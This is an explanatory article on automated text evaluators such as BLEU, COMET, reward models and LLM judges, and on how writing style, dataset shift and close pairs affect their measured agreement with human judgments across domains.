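# How writing style and dataset shift affect automated text evaluators, and whether evaluators can be made domain-robust

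## What is an automated text evaluator, and what does it mean for its domain to shift?

An automated text evaluator is a program that scores or ranks pieces of writing in place of a human reader. Researchers use evaluators to compare translation systems and chatbots, developers use them to train new language models, and schools and testing companies use them to grade essays. People use them mainly because they are fast. According to a 2002 paper that introduced an early evaluator, human evaluation of translations could take weeks or months, while developers were changing their translation systems daily. Most evaluators in use today are language models.

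An automated text evaluator is useful only to the extent that it agrees with people, so its makers check it against human judgments on a collection of texts. A domain is a body of texts alike in subject, genre, task or authorship. Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to train or validate an evaluator and the data it is later used on. Many evaluators agree well with people in one domain but poorly in another. A common explanation is that they have learned to reward style (wording, length, tone and formatting) rather than quality. Testing that explanation requires being clear about the kind of evaluator, how to measure its agreement with people, and exactly what changed between the two sets of data.

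### The main kinds of evaluator

The oldest kind counts words. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, started from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional human one. Their example sets two English versions of a Chinese sentence against three human reference translations. The good version, which begins "It is a guide to action", shares 17 of its 18 words with the references, and the clumsy version shares 8 of its 14. A cap on repeated words keeps a candidate reading "the the the the the the the" from scoring 7 out of 7 (it gets 2). BLEU applies the same count to sequences of one, two, three and four words, giving match rates p₁ to p₄, and combines them:

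BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, equal to 1 when the candidate text is longer than the reference text and otherwise to e^(1 − r/c), where r is the reference length and c the candidate length. The method's designers pointed out a weakness in it. A translation with the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" scores lower if every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such errors to cancel out over a large test set, but did not expect the score of any single sentence to be reliable.

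Fine-tuned metrics replace the counting with a trained model. *COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) trains a multilingual language model to predict human scores from the source sentence, the translation and a human reference. Google's MetricX-25 is a current example. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) shows a sample input in which the reference reads "It was like having felt a draught from a grave" and the translation has "draft" for "draught". BLEU would treat that as a mismatch. A fine-tuned metric can learn from human scores how much the spelling should lower the score, if at all.

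A reward model also outputs a number, but it learns from people's choices of the better of two responses to the same request. The usual training method treats the chance that people prefer the first response as 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores for the two responses. It then adjusts the model until its scores fit the recorded choices. For two replies to "How do I politely decline an invitation?" a reward model might output 1.8 and 0.3, and only the gap between those numbers is meaningful. Developers then train another language model to write responses that score highly. For example, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a project on automated peer review, uses the score of a model called POLAR-7B as part of the reward.

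Judges are language models that give a verdict in words or numbers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical prompt, in which the judge is given an article and two summaries and has to choose the better summary. Some judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. One of these, TASER, runs on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and competed in the 2025 evaluation contest at WMT, the annual machine translation conference.

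Essay scorers are defined more by what they are used for than by how they are built. They take a student's essay and return a grade, such as 4 out of 6, sometimes with separate marks for organisation or grammar. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) works with judges that score against a rubric, a written statement of what earns each mark. *BenGER* (2026) also uses a rubric, comparing a judge with human reviewers one dimension at a time on solutions to German law problems.

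### Scoring one text and choosing between two

Some evaluators score one text at a time, while others read two texts together and pick the better one. Scores can also be used to choose between two texts, but with LLM judges this choice often differs from the one made by comparing the texts directly. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong et al., 2024) notes that a judge may give text A a 5 and text B a 4 and still fail to pick A when it sees both. A judge that compares pairs can also pick A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible when ranking by fixed scores. The order in which the two texts appear can also affect its choice.

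However, language models agree with people more when they compare two texts than when they score one, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues. Pairwise comparison also avoids the question of how generously to score, which matters a good deal when an evaluator moves to a new domain.

### Measuring agreement with people

Four measures recur in this literature. Pairwise accuracy is the share of text pairs in which the evaluator prefers the text that people preferred, so that guessing gives 50%. Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same texts. One common version, Kendall's tau, counts the pairs that evaluator and people order the same way (concordant) and the pairs they order differently (discordant):

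τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

With no ties, τ is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the evaluator's scores and the human ones. Exact match is the share of texts on which the two scores are identical.

Which evaluator is better can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose a teacher gives four essays the grades 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a six-point scale, and two evaluators grade the same essays.

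| Evaluator's grades | Pairwise accuracy | Kendall's tau | Mean squared error | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 2, 3, 5, 4 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.5 | 50% |

The evaluator in the upper row scores every essay one mark too high but ranks them all correctly. A school could use it to pick prize essays, but not to award a pass at grade 3. An evaluator's scores can shift like this in a new domain while its ranking stays accurate. If a study reports only exact match, the shift will look like a collapse in performance.

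Exact match is also a strict measure on fine scales because it counts near misses as disagreements. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three language-model judges gave identical marks on a five-point scale 59% of the time and came within one point of each other 92% of the time. Some studies use Cohen's kappa, (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which corrects for matches expected by chance.

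Ordinary linear correlation (Pearson's r) is also common, and it tends to make an evaluator look better than pairwise accuracy does. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of only about 67%. *In the Blind* (2026) measured three translation metrics both ways on data from WMT's 2025 contest. Correlations with human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.55 depending on the language pair, and all three metrics had pairwise accuracies of 56–58%. Correlation is undefined when an evaluator gives every text the same score, as happened in *BenGER*, where the judge gave all 15 machine-written solutions the same mark on some rubric dimensions.

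An evaluator's measured accuracy also depends on whether it compares single texts or whole systems. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) recounts that pairwise accuracy in translation research began as the fraction of pairs of translation systems that a metric ranks in the same order as humans do. A system's score averages over many texts, which hides a lot of error. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4.1 did better than chrF, a simple metric that counts matching runs of characters, at ordering systems (0.849 to 0.789) but worse at ordering translations of the same passage (0.489 to 0.554).

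### Why human agreement limits the scores

An evaluator cannot agree with everyone when people disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every chatbot turn, and all five gave the same label on only about a quarter of the items. The automated judge's agreement with the most common label closely tracked how much the people agreed with each other.

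An automated evaluator can agree with human readers more often than they agree with each other, so human agreement is not strictly the ceiling it is often called. Suppose each reader's verdict matches the majority view 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two readers then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while an evaluator that always returned the majority view would agree with any one reader 80% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the same thing in simulation. Their model agreed with two noisy simulated annotators at 0.67 on the F1 scale (a measure that balances false alarms against misses), while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.58. The model still tended to do better where the annotators agreed more.

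*The “Problem” of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that much of the disagreement between readers is genuine rather than noise, because some questions are subjective or have several plausible answers. A fall in an evaluator's accuracy from one domain to another therefore means little until someone has measured human agreement in both. An accuracy of 70% where two readers agree on 72% of pairs may be better than 80% where they agree on 95%.

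### Four things that can change

A school might acquire a judge validated on chatbot answers and use it to choose the better of two essays by fifteen-year-olds. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes such a validation, in which six models answered 80 questions and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The school's use differs from that validation in at least four ways.

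The questions are different, and can shift in both subject and difficulty. Chatbot users ask for code, travel plans and explanations, while the school has set an essay on whether towns should ban cars from their centres.

The texts also differ. The validation answers were written by language models, which spell correctly and often use headings and bullet points. The essays were written by teenagers, whose spelling is sometimes poor and who use no bullet points. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that, in all but one of the models tested, judges increasingly favour summaries by language models over summaries by people as the two share fewer words. The model's summary may sometimes be better, so this does not prove the judges wrong, but it does mean that validation on machine-written text is a weak guide to how they judge human writing.

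The labels now come from teachers instead of graduate students. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, compared professional translators with non-experts on the same translations. The professionals agreed with each other more and were better at telling human translations from machine ones. An evaluator's measured accuracy can therefore change when different people supply the labels, even if the texts stay the same.

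Finally, the criterion, which is the quality the evaluator is meant to measure, can change. The chatbot voters were choosing the more helpful answer, while the teachers may be grading the soundness of an argument. The criterion can change even when the text does not. Juraska and colleagues needed one model, MetricX-25, to match two human scoring schemes, so its input includes a label naming the scheme it should predict.

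In practice these changes happen together, and the last two are particularly hard to separate. In the original test of BLEU, Papineni and colleagues had ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers rate the same translations. The English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency, rated one human translator significantly above the other. The Chinese speakers did not distinguish between the two, and the researchers suspected that they had focused more on whether the meaning was right. Changing the labellers had apparently also changed the criterion, without anyone writing that down.

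### Separating question shift from response shift

The first two changes have a convenient notation. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe a pairwise judge as a function from a question and two responses to a verdict, with optional reasoning along the way:

(Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V)

Here C is the reasoning and V the verdict. The judge's inputs then come from a product of distributions:

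𝒳 = 𝒬 × ℛ × ℛ

𝒬 is the distribution of questions, described by their subject and difficulty. ℛ is the distribution of responses, described by their style, content that reflects the writer's ability, and the quirks of a particular model family. Test data may differ from training data in 𝒬, ℛ, or both. Singh and colleagues hold 𝒬 fixed and change ℛ to test judges on stronger models' responses, and do the reverse to test them on unseen questions.

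For the school, the formula suggests two intermediate experiments. Chatbots could write essays on the school's topics, which changes the questions but keeps the same kind of author. Students could also answer the original chatbot questions, which changes only the kind of author. If the judge does well on the chatbots' essays and badly on the students' answers, the problem is more likely to be the students' writing than the school's topics.

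Despite the multiplication sign, responses are not independent of questions. One draws a question and then two responses to it, and a harder question will usually change how people write. The formula also has no symbol for the labellers or the criterion. Singh and colleagues could leave these out because their questions had checkable answers, so only one response in each pair was correct, whoever did the marking. With essays, the judgment can depend on the reader and the rubric, so the school would need to keep both the same across the two experiments.

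### Style and quality

Style consists of the features of a text that can change while its content stays the same. A student can make the same argument about cars in short or long sentences, with or without spelling mistakes, under headings or in one block. Quality is defined by the evaluation criterion. If the criterion is soundness of argument, an evaluator that marks the essay down for its spelling is relying on a shortcut, a feature that correlated with quality in its training data but is not part of what it should measure.

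The same deduction is correct if the rubric awards marks for spelling. Many criteria include style in this way. For example, one version of COMET is trained on human scores based on three types of translation error, which Rei and colleagues list as style, fluency and accuracy. An evaluator trained on those scores ought to respond to style, and a test that counted every such response as a fault would be using the wrong criterion. The complaint that an evaluator judges style instead of quality therefore makes sense only after someone has specified the criterion.

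Literary merit is the hardest case. Two stories can have the same plot but differ in everything that makes one of them worth reading, such as rhythm, word choice and tone. Rewriting that story in plain prose keeps its events but may destroy its merit. If it does, an evaluator that gives both versions the same score has failed at its task.

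## How much accuracy do trained evaluators lose on new kinds of text?

Researchers usually measure the effect of dataset shift by training an evaluator on one body of text and testing it on another. The drop in accuracy from the old texts to the new ones can overstate the effect, because the new texts may be harder for any evaluator to judge. Suppose an evaluator trained on chatbot answers picks the better answer 80% of the time but the better student essay 70% of the time. If an evaluator trained on student essays also picks the better essay 70% of the time, training on chatbot answers instead of essays did not reduce accuracy on the essays.

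A fairer calculation keeps the test texts the same and changes the training data. The loss is the accuracy of an evaluator trained on data from the test domain minus the accuracy of one trained on other data. Not every study reports this figure, but most publish the numbers needed to calculate it. Losses are usually modest when the training and test data differ only in the kind of text, and can be much larger when the task differs too.

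### Translation metrics on biomedical text

The human scores used to train COMET and similar metrics come mainly from earlier WMT contests, which often reuse domains such as news from year to year. In 2022 WMT's organisers recommended fine-tuned metrics and described them as robust to different domains. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) asked whether these metrics did well partly because their training and test data were so similar.

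To find out, they collected about 25,000 human judgments of biomedical translations in 11 language directions. The source texts were abstracts of academic papers, and the translations came from 21 entrants in a 2021 WMT contest. Linguists with experience of medical texts marked each error and graded its severity. The abstracts shared somewhat less vocabulary with WMT's usual domains than those domains shared with each other. The average overlap was 44% for biomedical text, 49% for news and 58% for conversation.

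Comparing a metric's correlation with human scores on the two test sets would have been unfair because a smaller share of the biomedical translations had errors to detect. The linguists found no errors in 72% of the biomedical sentences, against 45% in the WMT data. Zouhar and colleagues therefore used three overlap metrics as a baseline: BLEU, chrF and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference). These metrics are not trained on human scores, so the researchers assumed that domain shift would not affect them. They then measured how far each other metric's correlation exceeded the average for these three.

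| Evaluator | Kendall's tau, WMT | Kendall's tau, biomedical | Lead over baseline, WMT | Lead over baseline, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap metrics (average) | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| COMET, trained on overall ratings | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET, trained on ratings and marked errors | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT, another fine-tuned metric | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
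| GEMBA, a prompted language model | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

The average lead of the seven fine-tuned metrics in the study fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.145 to 0.051. BERTScore, which compares a translation with the reference using a language model's internal representations of the words, is not trained on human scores, and it kept most of its lead. This suggests that fine-tuning on WMT scores caused the fall. However, GEMBA lost its entire lead, although the researchers knew of no such fine-tuning in its case. They could not rule it out because the company behind the underlying model had not published its training data.

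The size of the fall also depends heavily on the baseline. For the COMET version trained on marked errors, the lead over BLEU shrinks from 0.194 to 0.036, while the lead over TER shrinks only from 0.188 to 0.149. BLEU's correlation rose between the two test sets while TER's fell, so the change of domain affected at least one of them.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it keeps the test texts the same. Zouhar and colleagues added biomedical judgments to COMET's training data and measured its correlation on biomedical text again. The correlation rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 judgments and to 0.328 with 6,000. The lack of biomedical training data had therefore lowered COMET's correlation by at least 0.041, which would be about two percentage points of pairwise accuracy on a test set without ties. The full loss may be larger, since 6,000 judgments is few compared with the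 71,000 available for WMT's usual domains. But the first 1,000 judgments gave more than half of the improvement.

The researchers also tested whether COMET had been trained on too little biomedical text. They trained its underlying language model on more of it before fine-tuning on human scores. This improved BERTScore, which uses the same underlying model, but not COMET. COMET's weakness therefore seems to come from the human scores used in fine-tuning, not from unfamiliar vocabulary.

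COMET lost much of its advantage on biomedical text, but it was still the best choice among the metrics studied. Its best version had a correlation of 0.284, the highest of any metric, while BLEU had 0.213. The study covered only one unfamiliar domain, so it cannot show how typical the loss is.

### Later evidence on translation metrics

Some translation metrics work without a human reference translation. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, argues that these metrics are especially vulnerable to domain mismatch because they depend on scarce human annotations. The biomedical data support this only weakly. Between the two test sets, a version of COMET that used no reference fell by 0.089, from 0.294 to 0.205, while the comparable version with a reference fell by 0.079.

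In WMT's 2025 contest, simple metrics surprisingly beat trained ones at ordering translations of the same passage. Lavie and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.558 for YiSi-1, which works much like BERTScore, with chrF close behind. COMET-22 scored 0.539 and the newer MetricX-25 scored 0.530, so the gap is only two or three percentage points. The organisers had chosen unusually difficult source texts, used longer passages and added many languages. Any of these changes could have hurt the trained metrics, but the organisers did not settle on an explanation.

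COMET-22 ranked whole translation systems less accurately than chrF, partly because some developers had tuned their systems to score well on automated metrics, and COMET was a likely target. With those systems removed, COMET-22's agreement with people rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's barely moved (0.789 to 0.786). The tuned systems therefore accounted for most of COMET-22's deficit. Popular evaluators are more prone to this kind of dataset shift, because developers are more likely to optimise for metrics that others use.

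The 2026 contest was designed to compare trained and general-purpose evaluators again. WMT (2026) plans to include xCOMET, a trained metric, and prompted models such as GPT-5.6 Terra as baselines. It also asks entrants to run their evaluators on extra test sets, some focused on particular domains.

### Judges trained on older models' answers

For judges of chatbot answers, the texts change whenever a company releases a new model. Singh and colleagues call how long a trained judge stays useful its shelf life. Their main experiment used DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. Nine language models answered each problem 20 times. The older, weaker group got 17–26% of their answers right, and the newer, stronger group got 42–50%.

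The researchers then paired a right answer with a wrong answer to the same problem. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising a better model's style. The weak and strong test sets also used the same problems.

The researchers trained three language models as judges, on either weak or strong answers. One training method had the judge imitate correct verdicts and explanations written by GPT-4o. A second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), taught it to prefer correct verdicts to incorrect ones, and a third combined the two. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge picked the right answer in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25% rather than 50%.

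Two of their measures describe what happens when newer models arrive. In the formulas, J is the judge, with a label for the answers it trained on, and the label on Acc (accuracy) gives the answers used to test it:

FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak)

RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak)

FutureProof is the change in an old judge's accuracy when it evaluates new answers instead of old ones. RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained by training the judge on new answers instead of old ones. The table gives the accuracy of judges trained with the combined method, measured on problems absent from training.

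| Judge | Trained on | Accuracy on weak answers | Accuracy on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Nothing extra | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak answers | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong answers | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Nothing extra | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak answers | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Ministral-8B | Strong answers | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | Nothing extra | 40.8% | 38.0% |
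| Mistral-24B | Weak answers | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Strong answers | 68.5% | 71.1% |

For Mistral-24B, FutureProof is −6.2 points (65.2 − 71.4) and RefreshAdvantage is 5.9 points (71.1 − 65.2). FutureProof was negative for all three models under all three training methods, averaging −3.6 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that judges trained on older answers struggle with newer ones.

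However, the same models also did worse on strong answers before any judge training, by an average of 3.5 points. So FutureProof mostly shows that strong models' answers are harder to judge. RefreshAdvantage is the better measure of what outdated training data costs, because it compares two judges on the same answers. It ranged from 0.3 to 7.6 points and averaged 4.1. (The paper's text gives the 7.6 to Mistral-24B trained with DPO, but its table of raw accuracies gives that judge 4.4 and puts the 7.6 with Ministral-8B and the combined method.)

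Judges lost almost four times as much accuracy moving from old, weak answers to new, strong ones as they did moving the other way. On weak answers, judges trained on strong answers scored on average only 1.1 points below judges trained on weak ones, and in three of the nine cases they scored higher.

A likely reason is that strong models make subtler mistakes. A weak model might multiply where it should add, which a judge can catch with a fairly crude check. A strong model might overlook one case in an otherwise sound solution, and a judge has to follow the argument to notice. A judge that has learned to follow arguments may also be able to spot crude mistakes, as people usually can. The untrained models' difficulty with strong answers fits this explanation, but Singh and colleagues did not test it directly.

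The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers 14 fields and depends more on knowledge. RefreshAdvantage there ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points. Even on the maths problems, judges trained on old, weak answers kept most of the benefit of training. Mistral-24B scored 38.0% on strong answers without training, 65.2% after training on weak answers and 71.1% after training on strong ones, so training on weak answers gave about four-fifths of the improvement that training on strong ones did.

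Updating an old judge worked less well than training a new one. Singh and colleagues took judges trained with DPO on weak answers and trained them for one more round on strong answers. On new problems, raw accuracy barely improved for two of the models. Mistral-24B rose from 65.4% to 66.1% on strong answers and Ministral-8B stayed at about 55%, while the same models trained from scratch on strong answers reached 69.7% and 59.2%. Only Llama-3.1-8B closed much of the gap. Singh and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as a more balanced adaptation to both kinds of answer.

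### Unfamiliar questions

New questions can hurt a judge's performance more than answers from new models do. Singh and colleagues also tested each judge on fresh answers to the problems it had trained on and on unfamiliar problems from the same collection. The judges did 4.9 points worse on the unfamiliar problems on average, and one did 10.2 points worse. The untrained models did about equally well on both sets, so the unfamiliar problems were not simply more difficult.

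The judges had probably memorised something about the training problems, perhaps the correct answers, which would help them recognise a correct solution without checking its reasoning. A developer who tests a judge on new answers to old questions will therefore overestimate its accuracy on new questions. A similar problem arises with essay scorers whenever a school sets a new topic.

The maths problems in both sets came from one source and were very similar, so by most definitions the domain did not change. Even so, the loss was slightly larger than the loss from outdated answers. Part of what looks like poor transfer to a new domain may therefore be ordinary overfitting, which would reduce accuracy on any new question.

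### Judges on each other's tests

In the shelf-life experiments, the judges always did the same task, choosing the correct one of two answers. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested a bigger change by running four published judges on test sets that other teams had built. JudgeLM and PandaLM choose between two responses, Prometheus scores a single response, and Auto-J can do either.

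| Judge | Accuracy on JudgeLM's test | Accuracy on PandaLM's test | Correlation on Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 54.2% | 45.3% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 |

Changing the form of the task reduced performance the most. The figures for Prometheus on the first two tests come from scoring each response separately and comparing the scores. When Huang and colleagues asked it to choose between the responses directly, it got only 25% and 29%. JudgeLM and PandaLM also did badly when they had to give scores.

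Judges that choose between responses transferred better, but unevenly. Huang and colleagues trained another model on PandaLM's data, using the same base model as JudgeLM. It scored 72.4% on PandaLM's test, which puts JudgeLM's loss there at about 4 points. On JudgeLM's test, PandaLM scored 16 points lower than JudgeLM. JudgeLM may have transferred better because it learned from the responses of 11 models, while PandaLM learned from those of five. But some of the 16-point gap may reflect different standards rather than poorer judgment, because GPT-4 labeled JudgeLM's training and test data, while GPT-3.5 labeled PandaLM's training data.

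Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a task-specific classifier, a program that sorts inputs from one source into fixed categories. To test this, they trained three kinds of model on the same data. The first wrote its verdict in words, as judges normally do. The second was the same language model but output only a category or number. The third was DeBERTa, a model about one-twentieth the size that cannot write text.

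All three models did about equally well on JudgeLM's test, with accuracies of 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. They also tended to give the same verdicts, with F1 agreement of 83–85 with each other, against 64–65 with GPT-4. GPT-4 was about as accurate on this test, so the three models must have agreed partly because they made the same mistakes. The ability to write added almost nothing, and the training data largely determined the verdicts. But DeBERTa did much worse on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the texts were too long for it.

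A classifier of this kind can be expected to ignore changes to its instructions, and the judges mostly did. When Huang and colleagues rewrote Auto-J's prompt to ask specifically about factual accuracy or toxicity, Auto-J's accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points on each of four tests. But on a safety test, a rewritten prompt raised its accuracy from 72% to 87%. They conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions, but the safety result suggests that Auto-J kept some of it.

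The judges also did badly on LLMBar, a test that includes pairs where the wrong answer is longer or more fluent. They chose correctly in only 17–47% of these pairs, depending on the judge and the type of pair, compared with 64–77% for GPT-4. They were also far behind GPT-4 on LLMBar's ordinary pairs (53–70% against 94%), so style cannot be the whole explanation.

The case against fine-tuning is incomplete because Huang and colleagues compared small fine-tuned judges with GPT-4, not with the same small models before fine-tuning. GPT-4 might have done better simply because it was a much more capable model. Singh and colleagues later made the missing comparison and found that fine-tuning helped a great deal, even on answers from unfamiliar models. Their judges did worse on unfamiliar questions, however, which supports part of the original argument. Fine-tuned judges do seem to overfit, but at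 least when the task stays the same, they can still be much better than the models they started from.

A judge's uncertainty can give some warning that its verdict may be wrong. Huang and colleagues measured how concentrated a judge's probabilities were over the possible next words in its verdict, and subtracted the same measure for its base model. They sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. For JudgeLM, this raised average accuracy over four tests from 69.7% to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% that GPT-4 reached alone. The biggest gain was on the safety test, which was unlike JudgeLM's training data.

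### Transfer that works better one way

An earlier study, *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (Zhao, Lala and Kawahara, 2020), found a similar imbalance between directions. Its evaluator reads a conversation and scores how appropriate the next reply is. It started from RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on general text, and learned from 720 replies that people had rated on a five-point scale. The researchers trained one version on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, and another on PersonaChat, in which people chat while playing assigned characters.

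On PersonaChat, the DailyDialog version had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.75 for the version trained on PersonaChat, a loss of 0.06. The loss was larger on DailyDialog, where the PersonaChat version scored 0.50 and the DailyDialog version 0.64, a difference of 0.14. The DailyDialog version scored higher on PersonaChat than on DailyDialog because PersonaChat was easier to judge.

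These figures come from test sets of only about 90 replies. At that size, a correlation of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.50 to 0.75, so the imbalance could be partly chance. The contrast with RUBER, an older evaluator, is much clearer. RUBER's correlation on PersonaChat was 0.58 when it had trained on PersonaChat and 0.12 when it had trained on DailyDialog. Its correlation on DailyDialog fell from 0.37 to 0.06 when it had trained on PersonaChat instead. RUBER used a weaker language model and had learned without human ratings, so we can't tell from this study which difference made the RoBERTa evaluator transfer better.

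In both this study and the one on shelf life, evaluators transferred better when trained on material that was harder to judge. DailyDialog was harder than PersonaChat, and strong models' answers were harder than weak models'. Two studies are not enough to establish a rule, and in the dialogue study the variety of the conversations might matter more than their difficulty. Still, a developer who can label only one kind of text should probably not choose the easiest. Labelling some of each may not take much more work, since the RoBERTa evaluator did almost as well with about 100 rated replies as with all 720.

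## When scores differ between test sets, is the evaluator or the test set responsible?

An evaluator that picks the better text 92% of the time on one test set and 64% on another may be judging equally well on both. The pairs in the second set may be closer in quality, or the people who labelled them may have made more mistakes. If there are few pairs, luck alone can produce a large difference. Simple arithmetic gives the size of these effects and helps to decide whether they explain evaluators' low scores on creative writing and AI safety research.

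### How close pairs lower accuracy

Suppose that each text has a true quality, measured in points, and that a judge's estimate of it has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. Comparing two texts involves two such errors, so the estimated difference has an error with a standard deviation of √2. The judge's accuracy is then:

accuracy = Φ(gap/√2)

Here gap is the true difference in quality, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The same judge has an accuracy of Φ(1.41), or 92%, when the gap is 2 points, and Φ(0.35), or 64%, when the gap is 0.5.

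A less precise judge can even get the higher score if the pairs it compares are further apart. With errors twice as large, it would still choose correctly in 76% of pairs that were 2 points apart, which is more often than the more precise judge does on closer pairs. This is another reason to compare evaluators on the same texts.

Close pairs also have less reliable labels, because people find them hard too. Suppose each label comes from one reader whose errors are as large as the judge's. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong.

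| True gap in quality | Judge picks the better text | Judge matches one reader's label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 92% | 86% |
| 1 point | 76% | 64% |
| 0.5 points | 64% | 54% |

On the closest pairs, a judge exactly as good as a human reader would score 54%, which looks like guessing.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, found the same pattern in people. AI safety researchers scored research proposals from 1 to 5, and Baig and colleagues checked how often other researchers ranked a pair the same way. For proposals answering the same question, agreement was 68% when the first researcher's scores were at least one point apart and 83% when they were at least two points apart. The 83% figure comes from fewer than 20 comparisons, but agreement on proposals answering different questions rose by the same amount, from 64% to 79%, in a larger sample.

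For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When accuracy is near 50%, the margin is ±3 points for 1,200 pairs, ±10 points for 92 pairs and ±30 points for 11 pairs.

Close pairs and random labelling mistakes pull accuracy towards 50%, but not below it. An evaluator whose accuracy is well below 50% on a large sample is probably rewarding something the labellers disliked.

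### Creative writing without the obvious errors

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested evaluators on pairs of creative texts in which neither text had serious errors. Writing instructors helped design tasks in 51 categories, from poems to marketing emails, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automated screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the task. Eleven trained annotators scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The resulting benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, which the paper describes as matched for correctness and length.

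They tried four reward models that output only a number and three that write out their reasoning before choosing.

| Reward model | Output | English accuracy | Chinese accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Number | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Number | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Number | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Number | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
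| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The numeric models averaged 52.7%. Ying and colleagues contrast this with the 95% that reward models have reached on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark that emphasises safety, factual accuracy and following instructions. They conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors rather than creative quality.

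The two benchmarks differ in many ways besides errors, including their subjects and labellers. A direct test would keep the same writing tasks and add pairs in which one text has errors. If the reward models did well on those pairs, the conclusion would be much stronger. Removing the flawed texts also removed the easiest pairs, which would lower the score of even an evaluator with good literary judgment.

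Still, close pairs probably can't explain the whole drop. In the formula above, going from 95% to 52.7% would require the typical gap to shrink from 2.3 points to 0.1. Ying and colleagues also kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 1. The preferred English texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6, so the annotators saw a clear difference between them.

The true differences are probably smaller than the scored ones, because choosing pairs with a large gap tends to select those where the annotators happened to exaggerate it. Ying and colleagues do not report how often their annotators agreed. They required at least two of three to prefer the same text, but three votes between two options always produce a majority, so this rule excluded pairs only when some annotators gave both texts the same score.

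However, the labels can't be mostly noise, because RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B matched 81.8% of the English ones. AceMath-7B matched only 46.8% of the same labels, so the evaluator must be responsible for that difference. This failure is not surprising, since AceMath's developers built it to judge mathematics. The average for the four numeric models hides the fact that one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, scored well above chance at 62.6%.

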